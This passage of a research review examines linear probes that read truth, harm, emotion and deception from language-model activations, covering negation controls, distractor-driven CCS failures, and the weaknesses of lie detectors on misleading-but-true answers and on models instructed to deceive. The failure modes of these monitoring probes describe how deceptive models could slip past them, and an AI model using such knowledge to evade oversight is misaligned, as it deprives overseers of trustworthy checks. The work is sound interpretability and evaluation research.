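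The second experiment used a more natural distraction. Each prompt stated that Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, thought the review was positive or negative. Her opinion was random. The probes mostly predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, showed a clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may have detected something simpler than what Alice believes, namely whether the last word of the prompt matched the word in her opinion. This feature also satisfies the consistency condition, because a match in one member of a pair means a mismatch in the other, and it requires no representation of anyone's beliefs.

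In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and giving wrong answers whenever the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. It never stated her opinion on the text being classified. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on other topics. Two other label-free methods mostly gave the correct topic, so this result is weaker evidence against label-free probing in general. Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the CCS result on three other models, and they found that Alice's explicit opinions had a smaller effect than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

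### Prominence decides what the probe finds

A defender of CCS can reply that the theorems matter little if training usually produces a probe that tracks truth. Many probes have a low loss, and which one training finds depends on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others, and on which features are most prominent in the activations. CCS should then succeed wherever truth is the most prominent difference within the pairs, and sometimes it does succeed. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) reports 99% accuracy for CCS on city statements in Llama-2-7B.

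Their results also indicate that the consistency loss contributes little. Probes trained on the city pairs averaged 98% accuracy with the confidence loss alone and 70% with the consistency loss alone. A direction in which the activations hardly vary can satisfy the consistency loss, because every output is then close to 0.5. The confidence loss favours directions with large variation, and in well-made pairs the largest variation often comes from the difference between true and false statements.

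CCS fails when the difference between right and wrong answers isn't the most prominent contrast in the activations. Schouten and Bloem examined COPA, a set of questions about which of two events is the likelier cause or effect of a third. CCS averaged 59% accuracy when applied to the activation at the answer. The most prominent contrast was between pleasant and unpleasant answers, such as "I smiled at him" and "I confronted him". The second most prominent direction picked the right answer 70% of the time.

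The prompt also affects how prominent truth is in a model's activations. Laurito and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on claims that include common misconceptions, with and without an instruction to interpret them literally. Logistic regression trained with labels scored 81% in both cases. A method that uses no labels, and instead takes the direction of largest variation, scored 66% without the instruction and 79% with it.

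Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distractors before training. They averaged the two activations in each pair, grouped similar averages into clusters and normalised each cluster separately. If banana and shed prompts fall into different clusters, this removes the leftover difference between them. The accuracies below are for film reviews in Mistral-7B.

| Distractor | CCS | CCS with clusters | Largest variation | Largest variation with clusters | Logistic regression with labels |
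|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | .53 | .77 | .51 | .81 | .94 |
| Alice's opinion | .56 | .77 | .68 | .69 | .85 |

The remedy assumes that a pair's average contains no information about truth, which is doubtful for plain sentences and their negations. On the two-direction account, such a pair averages to μ + τ t_P, which depends on whether the names belong together and so reveals which member is true. If the clusters formed along t_P, all the affirmative sentences in a cluster would have the same truth value, and normalisation would remove t_G.

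Canavan and colleagues found no appreciable gain from clustering in Llama-3.1-8B. Their prompts gave a professor's answer to a maths problem, which matched one of two solutions at random, and then asked which solution was more correct. Most of the methods they tested lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy with this distractor, compared with less than 5 with unusual punctuation and less than 2 with a change of tense. Clustering may have failed because the professor's answer was a different number in each problem, whereas Alice's opinion was always one of two words.

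Political leaning was an even stronger distractor. Canavan and colleagues took public statements that fact-checkers had rated and asked the model whether each was factually correct. Nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. These included a probe trained with labels on Marks and Tegmark's larger_than data, so a few labels from an easier task didn't solve the problem.

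Schouten and Bloem's own method returns a ranked list of directions instead of just one. It looks for directions in which the members of a pair cancel when added together, relative to how much they vary separately. They applied it to all four versions of each city statement, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not". The first direction separated true sentences from false ones, the second separated associated names from unassociated ones, and the third detected "not". These correspond to t_G, t_P and d. Each feature differs in the same number of pairs, so the order suggests that t_G was the longest of the three vectors at layer 16, where they read the model. Bao and colleagues' probes had failed in the same model a few layers earlier.

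This search requires knowing which four sentences belong together, but not which of them are true. Telling which direction represents truth then requires labels, though a few would be enough for city statements. No such labels exist for questions that nobody can answer, and Canavan and colleagues warn that a label-free method could then fail without anyone noticing.

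## Do these controls work for concepts other than truth?

Negation can test probes for concepts other than truth, but the researcher first has to decide how each probe should respond. Adding "not" to "Paris is in France" should reverse the output of a truth probe and leave the output of a topic probe unchanged. A probe that gives a sentence the same score with and without "not" therefore fails as a truth probe but may still be a good topic probe.

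Negation and other logical transformations follow less simple rules for concepts other than truth. "The film was not terrible" is less negative than "The film was terrible", but it isn't praise. A harm probe should respond to what a text endorses or requests, not to the dangerous words in it.

| Concept | Change to the text | Required response | Likely confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Add "not" to "Paris is in France" | Reverse | Association |
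| Topic | Add "not" to "Paris is in France" | None | Particular names |
| Sentiment | "Terrible" becomes "not terrible" | Move, but not always to the opposite | The word "terrible" |
| Emotion | "I feel afraid" becomes "I don't feel afraid" | Fall towards zero | The word "afraid" |
| Harmful claims | Quote the claim and reject it | Fall | Insults and names of groups |
| Harmful requests | "How to make a bomb" becomes "How to make bread" | Fall | The form of the request |
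| Deception | A true but misleading answer replaces a lie | Stay high | Falsehood |

### Harmful claims and their denials

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) made the most direct attempt to apply the negation test to harm. They trained linear CCS probes on matched pairs of harmful and safe statements and checked whether the outputs for the two statements in each pair were opposed. They call their method polarity-aware CCS, where "polarity" refers mainly to the contrast between harmful and safe statements.

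They used two types of pair. In an antagonistic pair, one statement negates the other. In a concurrent pair, the two statements express opposing views in different words, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". The first dataset has 622 pairs and mixes both types. The second has 625 pairs, which they describe as built strictly by negation. The third is a copy of the second with "not" replaced by the meaningless string "ttt".

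Each statement appears once with "Yes" after it and once with "No", so each pair gives four outputs. Write s₊ and s₋ for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and h₊ and h₋ for the harmful one. Separation accuracy is the share of statements whose averaged CCS score falls on the correct side of 0.5. Two further measures compare the outputs within a pair:

polar consistency = ½[(s₊ − h₋)² + (s₋ − h₊)²] × sign(s₊ − h₊) × sign(h₋ − s₋),

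contradiction index = s₊h₊ + s₋h₋.

Polar consistency is close to zero when the probe gives the same output for agreeing with the safe statement as for rejecting the harmful one. It is negative when the preferred statement depends on whether the ending is "Yes" or "No". The contradiction index is high when a probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The first two rows of the table are examples from Sadiekh and colleagues, and the others follow from the formulas.

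| Probe | s₊, s₋ | h₊, h₋ | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the safe statement | .92, .08 | .11, .89 | .001 | .17 |
| Favours the harmful statement | .14, .86 | .91, .09 | .003 | .20 |
| Always 0.5 | .5, .5 | .5, .5 | 0 | .50 |
| Detects the word "Yes" | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |

Neither measure shows which statement the probe scores higher, and nor do the CCS losses. An uninformative probe also gets a polar consistency of 0, which is the ideal value, so that measure means little without the other two.

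The 16 models range from 110 million to 9 billion parameters. Nine are small and mostly old, including versions of BERT, DeBERTa and GPT-2. The seven larger ones are three Llama models with 8 billion parameters and four Gemma 2 models with 2 or 9 billion. Separation accuracy exceeded 0.625 in 52.4% of layers in the larger models and reached 0.75 in 28%, compared with 19% and 1.6% in the small ones.

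Even where the larger models reached 0.75, the median contradiction index was 0.410. This is closer to the 0.50 of an uninformative probe than to the 0.17 in the first row. A probe would get an index of 0.410 if it gave about 0.71 to the endings it favoured and 0.29 to the others.

### What the meaningless marker shows

Replacing "not" with "ttt" changed the measures much more than rewording the pairs did. In the larger models, the average difference between the mixed and negation datasets was 0.030 for polar consistency and 0.073 for the contradiction index. The differences between the datasets with and without "not" were 0.274 and 0.322. Sadiekh and colleagues report that scores fell only in models that had separated harmful from safe statements well.

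In the extended version (2025), Sadiekh and colleagues give more detail about individual models and try five other replacements, including "moo", "432" and a row of slashes.

| Model | Separation with "not" | Effect of replacing "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, all four versions | Good in many layers | Accuracy fell with every replacement |
| GPT-2 Large | Moderate | Separation disappeared |
| GPT-2 | Poor | Measures fluctuated with the choice of replacement |
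| DeBERTa-large, tuned on hate speech | Good | Little change |

The fall in the Gemma models is evidence that their probes depended on "not". They must have used it together with other words, because "not" appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones. A probe that labeled every statement with "not" as harmful would be only about 53% accurate.

The weak models' steady accuracy is little evidence, because a probe already near chance has almost no accuracy to lose. The tuned DeBERTa model is more informative because its probe separated the statements well. That probe's accuracy barely depended on "not", so it probably relied on the rest of the wording.

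The dataset makes that possible because many of its pairs are not minimal negations. For example, it pairs "Women are not suited for leadership roles" with "Women excel in leadership roles". After the replacement, a probe can still recognise the safe statement by the word "excel".

Replacing "not" with "ttt" also damages the sentence. "Women are ttt suited for leadership roles" is still labeled harmful, although it no longer expresses a harmful claim. Any probe that uses the whole sentence should do worse on such statements, whatever concept it tracks. Replacing "not" with an ordinary word such as "very", as Kletz and colleagues did in their test of BERT, would keep the sentence grammatical, and the researcher could then relabel it.

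More seriously, the control can't separate harm from truth or approval. CCS is used to detect whether "Yes" or "No" is the better response to a statement. Most of the harmful statements in the dataset are also false or widely rejected, so a probe for truth or social approval would also separate the pairs and lose accuracy when "not" was removed. Separating these concepts requires statements in which harm and falsehood don't occur together, such as harmless errors ("Paris is in Japan") and accurate but dangerous instructions.

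The results therefore support only the claim that, in some models, the direction CCS finds responds to negation in statements about social groups. They don't establish that the direction represents harm or that a model "believes" the safe statements.

### Harmful requests and quoted hate

Tests of harmful-request probes usually replace the dangerous content instead of adding "not". In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last layer's activation at the last token to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary instructions. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread", and then reword the harmless versions.

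The table gives accuracy on requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, for probes whose harmless training examples came from the Alpaca dataset.

| Model | Original test | Harmless, same structure | Harmless, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probe for Llama-3.1-8B labelled about four fifths of the harmless rewrites as harmful, and most of those errors disappeared when the wording changed. It had evidently learned the typical form of a request in AdvBench. The training data contained no harmless requests in that form, so training did not correct this. A truth dataset without negated statements has the same gap.

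The probes also raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of safe requests that contain dangerous-sounding words, such as "How to kill a Python process". *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports a related problem. Many of the words that scored highest on its harmfulness probes were relevant, but "say", "top" and "stopped" were also among them.

Wang and colleagues argue that the models themselves understand harm, because they classified at least 96.5% of requests correctly when asked directly. But those requests came from the original datasets, where a classifier that only counted words and short phrases was also usually over 95% accurate. The models' answers to the harmless rewrites would be better evidence.

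None of these experiments tests a negated request, such as "How do I avoid making chlorine gas when I clean?" No one seems to have published a negation test for refusal probes, which predict whether a model will decline a request.

The available figures for quoted and negated hate speech come from models' answers, not from probes. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports error rates on HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate speech detectors. Llama 3 misclassified 94% of the sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it and 37% of those that negate a hateful statement. Flan-T5 misclassified 85% and 22%, respectively.

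Quotation was much harder than negation for both models, so a harm probe that handles "not" correctly could still fail on quoted text. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, found the same kind of error in detecting misinformation. Prompts that explained the difference between using words and mentioning them reduced the errors. A model's activations can distinguish cases that its answers get wrong, as with the truth of negated statements, so we can't infer from these error rates how well a probe would do.

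### Sentiment and emotion

People's judgements of negated phrases don't follow a simple rule that sentiment probes could be expected to match. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) compared two common assumptions with human ratings of negated phrases. One is that negation reverses a word's sentiment score s, giving −s. The other is that negation shifts the score by a fixed amount b in the opposite direction, giving s − sign(s) × b. If "terrible" scores −0.9 and b = 0.6, "not terrible" would score +0.9 under the first assumption and −0.3 under the second.

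Neither assumption fitted the ratings. Negation usually changed the ratings of strongly positive or negative words the most, but words with similar ratings could have very different ones once negated. "Will not" and "cannot" also had larger effects than phrases built on "could" or "may". A sentiment control therefore needs a human rating for each negated phrase, and the researcher should compare the probe's scores with those ratings instead of reversing the labels.

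*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that negating a sentiment word flips its score along a sentiment direction in GPT-2 Small, so the score doesn't depend on the word alone. The flip doesn't show that the new score is correct, because "not terrible" shouldn't score as the full opposite of "terrible".

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, report a different response to negation in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They computed a direction for each of 171 emotions from short stories the model had written about characters feeling that emotion. They compared statements about feeling an emotion with statements about not feeling it. In early layers, the emotion word produced similar positive scores in both. By the late layers, the score had dropped to nearly zero in the negated statements but remained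 strongly positive in the others.

An emotion probe's score should drop to zero when the emotion is negated, because someone who isn't afraid isn't necessarily calm. A probe in an early layer would miss the negation, as it would with truth.

A second test by Sofroniew and colleagues changes a message's meaning without using "not". A user reports taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol and feeling great. The score for "terrified" was higher for the dangerous 8,000 mg dose, but only in later layers. The two messages differ only in the dose, so the direction can't merely be detecting emotional words.

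*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) tests emotion probes on 96 vignettes that contain no emotion words. One conveys grief through a table set for two and an urn. In six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes distinguished the vignettes from neutral texts on the same topics with an AUROC of 1.0. Identifying which of eight emotions a vignette conveyed was harder, with an AUROC 1% to 7% lower than on texts with explicit emotion words. This test complements negation, which keeps the emotion word but removes the emotion.

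Emotion directions can also respond to negation words themselves. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), some of the highest scores on natural text fell on "don't", "didn't" and "couldn't". This was partly a general problem with extreme scores, since random directions peaked on tokens without emotional or other conceptual content 66.0% of the time, compared with 51.5% for emotion directions. An emotion control should include negated neutral sentences, such as "The shop isn't open", to measure how much negation alone changes the score.

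### Deception without a false statement

Deception probes often learn from examples in which a prompt tells the model to be honest or deceptive. If the model always obeys, the instruction and the lie coincide as completely as association and truth do in affirmative statements. *The Truth Was Never Gone* gives a formula for the overlap. With equal numbers of both instructions, the label "told to deceive" matches "lied" at a rate of

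½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive],

where d is how often the model lies under each instruction. If it lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 85% when told to deceive, the labels agree in 90% of cases. In one control, the responses stated no answer at all, so none of them could be a lie. The probes still separated the two instructions.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three datasets that separate truth from three such confounds. The first tests obedience. The model is told to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the researchers supply either "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, or "[11]", which is false but follows it. In the second, the false answer is more probable than the true one, and in the third, it matches the private belief of a character the model is playing. Each of the eight existing probes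 they tested failed on at least one dataset. A probe trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with instructions passed all three.

A probe that passes such tests and every negation test may be an excellent truth probe, but tracking truth is not enough to detect all deception, because true statements can also deceive. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) illustrates this with testimony from the American case *Bronston v. United States*. Asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, Bronston replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. The reply was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had a personal account.

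Negating a true but evasive reply would make it false but no less evasive. A truth probe's output should therefore reverse, but there is no reason to expect the same of a deception probe's.

Berger wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and an answer that was misleading but not false. When asked to deceive without lying and shown two examples, Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading answer 74 times, Llama-3.1-8B 67 times and Mistral-7B 22 times.

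Berger then trained truth probes on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, presented either alone or as replies to questions. The table gives the share of each kind of answer that the probes classified as false, which he counts as detecting deception.

| Model | Training format | Misleading | Lies | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statement alone | 54% | 84% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dialogue | 74% | 84% | 7% |
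| Mistral-7B | Statement alone | 57% | 79% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | Dialogue | 82% | 65% | 19% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Statement alone | 47% | 84% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Dialogue | 64% | 80% | 5% |

The probes trained on statements alone missed about half of the misleading answers, but a perfect truth probe would have missed all of them. The detections are therefore errors about truth, even though they are useful for finding misleading answers.

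Training probes on dialogues raised the detection rate, and Berger suggests that these probes may partly represent deceptiveness. They may instead respond to a mismatch between question and answer. For example, when the question is what a hippopotamus eats, the misleading answer describes what most African predators hunt. The Mistral dialogue probe gives the strongest reason for caution about reading these probes as deceptiveness detectors, because it flagged misleading answers more often than lies and was only 61% accurate on ordinary true and false statements.

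Changing the question while keeping the answer fixed would be a better control for deception. The sentence about predators is an honest reply to "What do most African predators hunt?" and a misleading one to the question about hippopotamuses. Its truth is the same in both cases, so a truth probe should give both replies the same score, and a deception probe should score the misleading one higher. The test also needs irrelevant replies that mislead nobody, since a probe that only detects a poor fit between question and answer would flag those too.

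## What can a probe that passes still be tracking?

A probe that passes every logical control may still be tracking something other than truth, because other properties of a statement also reverse with "not" and combine under "and" and "or" the way truth does. Examples are whether the statement matches what an encyclopedia says and whether it matches what a character believes. Logical controls also can't show that the probe will keep working when the text changes in other ways, or that the model uses the information the probe reads.

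### Opinions follow the same rules as truth

Suppose a source has an opinion on every statement and its opinions never conflict. Write b(A) = 1 if the source accepts statement A and b(A) = 0 if it rejects A. Then

b(not A) = 1 − b(A),

b(A and B) = b(A) × b(B),

b(A or B) = b(A) + b(B) − b(A) × b(B).

Truth obeys the same three rules. If the source is right about where Paris and Rome are, it is right about every statement built from those two facts with "not", "and" and "or". A probe that reads the source's opinions will therefore score the same on these statements as a probe that reads truth. Association fails the controls because adding "not" leaves it unchanged, which breaks the first rule.

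If the source is wrong about Paris, the plain sentence "Paris is in France" already separates the truth from the source's opinion, and negating it adds nothing. A compound sentence can hide the error. A source that puts Paris in Spain but Rome in Italy will still accept "Paris is in France or Rome is in Italy", which is true. To tell whether a probe tracks truth or a source's opinion, researchers need simple statements on which the two differ.

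Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that logical coherence can't pick out truth because too many other properties are also coherent. Their examples include being true in some other possible world, such as the world of a novel, and being believed by most Westerners.

Majority belief doesn't always follow the rules of logic. Suppose a third of people believe both A and B, a third believe only A, and a third believe only B. Two thirds then believe A and two thirds believe B, but only one third believes "A and B". What an encyclopedia supports can break the rules too, since on many subjects it supports neither a statement nor its negation. Logical controls could detect these failures if they used disputed or obscure subjects, but the usual controls use well-known facts, which nearly everyone agrees on and every encyclopedia covers.

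### When a character disagrees with the facts

Truth probes respond to what is true in a story. Ying and colleagues tested five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B, including fictional truth, as in "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. A probe for literal truth about the real world should not score the Frodo sentence above a false one about him. The result fits a probe that tracks something like "correct according to the relevant source".

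Role-play provides a harder test, because a character's beliefs can contradict what the model has learned about the world. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* used falsehoods that historical figures would have believed, such as the view in Darwin's time that an invisible "aether" carries light. Scores are scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to speak as a character raised the score of these falsehoods by only 0.05, to 0.43. A more thorough form of character training raised it by 0.124.

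The probe was evidently not tracking the character's beliefs, at least not primarily. But the score was 0.43 after rising by 0.05, so it was about 0.38 before any fine-tuning, well above the score of an ordinary falsehood. The probe may respond partly to how often people have asserted a claim. The paper warns that its probes might track coherence or the likelihood of a statement instead of belief.

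Von Klinski and colleagues test probes on cases where the truth conflicts with a character's belief. In one test, the prompt says that Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13 but leaves open whether she will say so. A probe that tracked only Nora's beliefs would have an AUROC near 0. The table gives results for three probes on Llama 3.3 70B, all trained on both affirmative and negated statements. The third was also trained on questions that the model had been told to answer wrongly.

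| What conflicts with truth | Plain statements | Chat format | Chat format with forced wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nora's belief | 0.62 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| A formatting instruction | 0.07 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| A character such as a flat-earther | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

Balanced polarity prevented the first two probes from relying on association, and both still worked when the false answer was more probable. But they ranked nearly every pair backwards when the true answer broke a formatting instruction. The change to chat format probably explains part of the plain-statement probe's weakness, but the chat-format probe did almost as badly on the formatting-instruction test.

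The third probe's perfect scores are less surprising because its training included similar conflicts between truth and instructions. The last row is better evidence for this probe. For that row, the researchers used 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, and placed both a true and a false answer after the same character prompt.

Even a probe that passes all three tests for known confounds can fail on these characters. One existing probe reads the model's answer to the follow-up question "Did you lie?". On Gemma 4 31B, it was nearly perfect on the first three conflicts in the table but had an AUROC of 0.171 on the last. It must have relied on some feature that the three tests didn't cover.

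*The Truth Was Never Gone* reproduces the problem in a game where the competing properties are known exactly. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit always matches the answer the rules require. In versions of Gemma-2-9B that had learned the game through rewards, probes trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000.

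Negation couldn't have revealed this beforehand, because replacing "the flag is 1" with "the flag is not 1" reverses both the truth of the statement and whether the rules require the model to assert it. Other checks on ally conversations have the same limit. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified new ally conversations perfectly but had AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals in place of allies.

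### "True and commonly believed"

Levinstein and Herrmann's list of properties that a truth probe might track instead includes combinations such as "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". Levinstein and Herrmann argue that checks on probabilities can't exclude them, because for any statement x and property P,

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1.

A probe could, for example, give x the probability that x is commonly believed, and give "not x" the probability that x is not commonly believed. The two scores would add up to 1, as they should, because the second description is the exact denial of the first.

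But such a probe would apply a different property to each sentence. It would score x by whether x is true and commonly believed, and "not x" by whether x is false *or* not commonly believed. If it used the first property for both, it would score "not x" by whether x is false *and* commonly believed to be false.

The difference shows up in common misconceptions. "Bats are blind" is false but widely believed, while "Bats are not blind" is true but not widely believed. The table shows what a probe would output if it tracked the same property in both sentences.

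| Property | "Bats are blind" | "Bats are not blind" | Sum | AUROC on misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Commonly believed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| True and commonly believed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| True or commonly believed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

For "Paris is in France" and its negation, all four properties give 1 and 0, so a negation test on undisputed facts can't distinguish them. On misconceptions, the test can detect the two combined properties without labels, because their scores for a sentence and its negation don't add up to 1. The scores for "commonly believed" do add up to 1 but are in the wrong order, so detecting it requires knowing which sentence is true.

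The identity still matters for probes trained to be consistent across pairs. Farquhar and colleagues proved that there is a probe that makes the necessary switch between affirmative and negated sentences. They did not prove that training will find it, or that the model represents the switch in a form a linear probe can read. A property that changes its meaning whenever "not" appears is a less natural candidate for what an ordinary truth probe tracks than a plain opinion is.

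Misconceptions work as a test because experts agree that they are false. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that researchers can only use statements they can label with confidence, which excludes claims such as "We are morally responsible for our choices". The labels for the remaining statements come from what the scientific community accepts, so truth and expert opinion coincide on them unless the experts are wrong. If the experts are wrong about a statement, its label is wrong too, and a probe for expert opinion will score better than a probe for truth. Labelled sentences cannot separate these two properties until someone discovers the error.

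### Features that never change in training

An experiment by Marks on LLaMA-2-13B suggests that a probe can also fail because of a feature that was the same in every training sentence, even though such a feature can't help the probe tell true from false.

Marks put "Alice:" before half of the pairs of city statements and their negations, and "Bob:" before the rest. The XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains 'not'" has no obvious use in predicting text. A linear probe that could read only the two separate features would classify at most 75% of cases correctly. Marks's probes at layer 14 classified the XOR perfectly or nearly perfectly, so the activations contained a direction for the XOR itself.

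The XOR direction depends on what the model learned in training, and doesn't arise simply because a large network performs many nonlinear operations. When Marks shuffled the numbers within each of the model's parameters and repeated the experiment, linear probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but they did no better than 75% on the XOR. The effect may not be universal, though. Another researcher, using a different model and product reviews, got no higher than 75% for the XOR of the name and the review's sentiment.

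XORs that involve truth are the ones that can mislead a truth probe. Let τ be +1 or −1 for truth, as before, and let c be +1 or −1 for some other feature, such as whether the text is about geography. Suppose the model represents truth along u and the XOR of truth with that feature along v. Leaving out a term that shifts true and false statements equally,

h ≈ μ + τu + τc v.

If c is always +1 in training, the probe learns u + v. When c becomes −1, the statement's score is

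τ(|u|² − |v|²).

This is the formula for negated statements, with u in place of t_G and v in place of t_P. A probe trained only on geography could invert on other subjects for the same reason that a probe trained only on affirmative statements inverts on negated ones. A negation control reveals the effect of only one such feature.

N features have about 2^N possible XORs. If all of them were as prominent as the features themselves, almost any change in the text would reduce a probe's accuracy to chance. But probes often work on new kinds of text. In Marks's data, a truth probe trained on "Alice:" statements worked well on "Bob:" statements.

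Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper by Farquhar and colleagues, had suggested that models compute such XORs, and Marks ran the experiment expecting to prove him wrong. Shah argued that probes still work because basic features are more prominent than their XORs. Training should devote more of a model's capacity to features that help it predict text, while XORs that arise as side effects should be weaker. Marks's plots support this explanation, since "not" and "Alice" appeared along the first and third directions of greatest variation, but their XOR was visible only from about the sixth onwards.

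A weak XOR does little harm on its own. If v is half as long as u, changing the feature reduces the score from 1.25|u|² to 0.75|u|², which still has the right sign. But if four such features are constant in training, with directions at right angles, and then all change together, the score falls to zero. A probe can therefore pass a separate test for each change and still fail on text that combines them.

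### Is t_G a single feature?

A reader of *Truth is Universal* asked whether its general truth direction, t_G, might also be a sum of features such as "true XOR French" and "true and at the end of a sentence". The paper's training statements were all short English sentences ending in a full stop, so its data couldn't rule this out. If "true XOR French" made up a large part of t_G, the probe could fail or invert on French text.

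One author agreed that they couldn't exclude this, since nobody can test every possible change. In its favour, the direction t_G had worked on new topics, new types of statement, more realistic scenarios and sentences ending in an exclamation mark. The author said that high confidence would require many more tests, and doubted whether "elementary" features exist at all.

In a later test, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens trained probes on texts that ended with the true or false claim. The probes did poorly when further conversation followed the claim. Ending every conversation with a request to consider whether it contained a lie improved the results greatly. A request to count letters also helped, though less, so part of the failure came from the change in how the text ended, a feature with no connection to truth.

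### Four standards for a belief

A probe that tracks truth reliably may still not show what the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for treating something inside a model as a belief, and a model can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires | What logical controls contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probe is mostly right about facts the model should know | Additional labelled statements about those facts |
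| Coherence | The probe's outputs fit together logically and survive rewording | A direct test of "not", "and" and "or" |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading the activations works across subjects | Evidence only if the statements cover several subjects |
| Use | The model relies on what the probe reads when it produces text | Nothing |

Neither accuracy nor coherence is a strong enough test alone. Azaria and Mitchell selected their probes for accuracy, and those probes failed on negation. CCS selects for coherence and often finds an irrelevant feature. Requiring both rules out much more, including Nora's mistaken belief and the presence of "not", but a probe that meets both standards could still be tracking what experts accept.

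Uniformity is partly a convenience for researchers. A model might store truth differently for cities and numbers and still have beliefs about both, but researchers would have no general way to read them. Herrmann and Levinstein regard the different truth directions for affirmative and negated statements as weak evidence against both uniformity and coherence. If researchers knew in advance which layer to use for each kind of sentence, they could count a method that switched between layers as uniform.

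### Changing the wording or the meaning of "true"

A coherent probe must do more than respond correctly to "not". It should give the same score to "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup", because they describe the same situation. It should also give a sentence the same score with or without a typo, as long as the meaning is still clear.

Probes often fail this part of the standard. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, rearranging the words into Yoda's word order, or machine-translating them into French and Spanish. They trained and tested new probes on each altered version. In Llama 3.1 8B, AUROCs were at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements and fell as the text became less like ordinary writing. Because each version had its own probes,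 the drop couldn't come from applying a direction learned on the original statements to altered ones. Translation lowered performance more than its effect on the text's probability would predict.

Some of these changes may stop the model from understanding the sentence, in which case no truth probe could succeed. Haller and colleagues found a similar decline on questions the model had answered correctly, but it had answered them in their original wording and may still have misread the altered versions.

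Negation was the exception and hardly affected the neural network probe. Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of truth is robust to negation and that the probes caused the earlier failures. Their design can't establish this, because a probe trained and tested only on negated statements can succeed by tracking association and treating weaker association as a sign of truth.

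In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) changed which statements counted as true instead of changing their wording. They trained linear probes on 21 models to separate true statements from all others, including fictional statements ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") and statements about invented places ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"). They then relabelled the fictional statements or those about invented places as true, retrained the probes, and counted how many factually true statements the original probes had accepted but the retrained ones rejected.

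The probes changed little. The median share of truths they rejected stayed below 2% for city locations, 4% for medical treatments and 8% for word definitions. The models' own answers were much less stable. After reading 100 statements about invented places, the median model stopped accepting just over half of the true city statements it had accepted before. After fictional statements, the share was 17% to 27%.

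This stability is weaker evidence about truth than it may seem. The real truths kept their label in both rounds of training, so training favored a new probe that still accepted them, whatever feature it used. The two measures also involve different changes, because retraining a probe doesn't affect the model's activations, while adding 100 statements to a prompt does. Dies and colleagues show that a linear probe can fit a broader definition of truth without losing many of the original truths, but not which definition, if either, the model itself uses.

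### Information the model doesn't use

To meet the standard of use, a probe must read something the model relies on. Levinstein and Herrmann show how a probe can fail this standard using the example of a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster can predict prices very well by reversing the uncle's advice, but those predictions aren't the uncle's beliefs, and he doesn't act on them when he buys shares. Similarly, a probe can use information in the activations to make accurate judgements that play no part in what the model writes.

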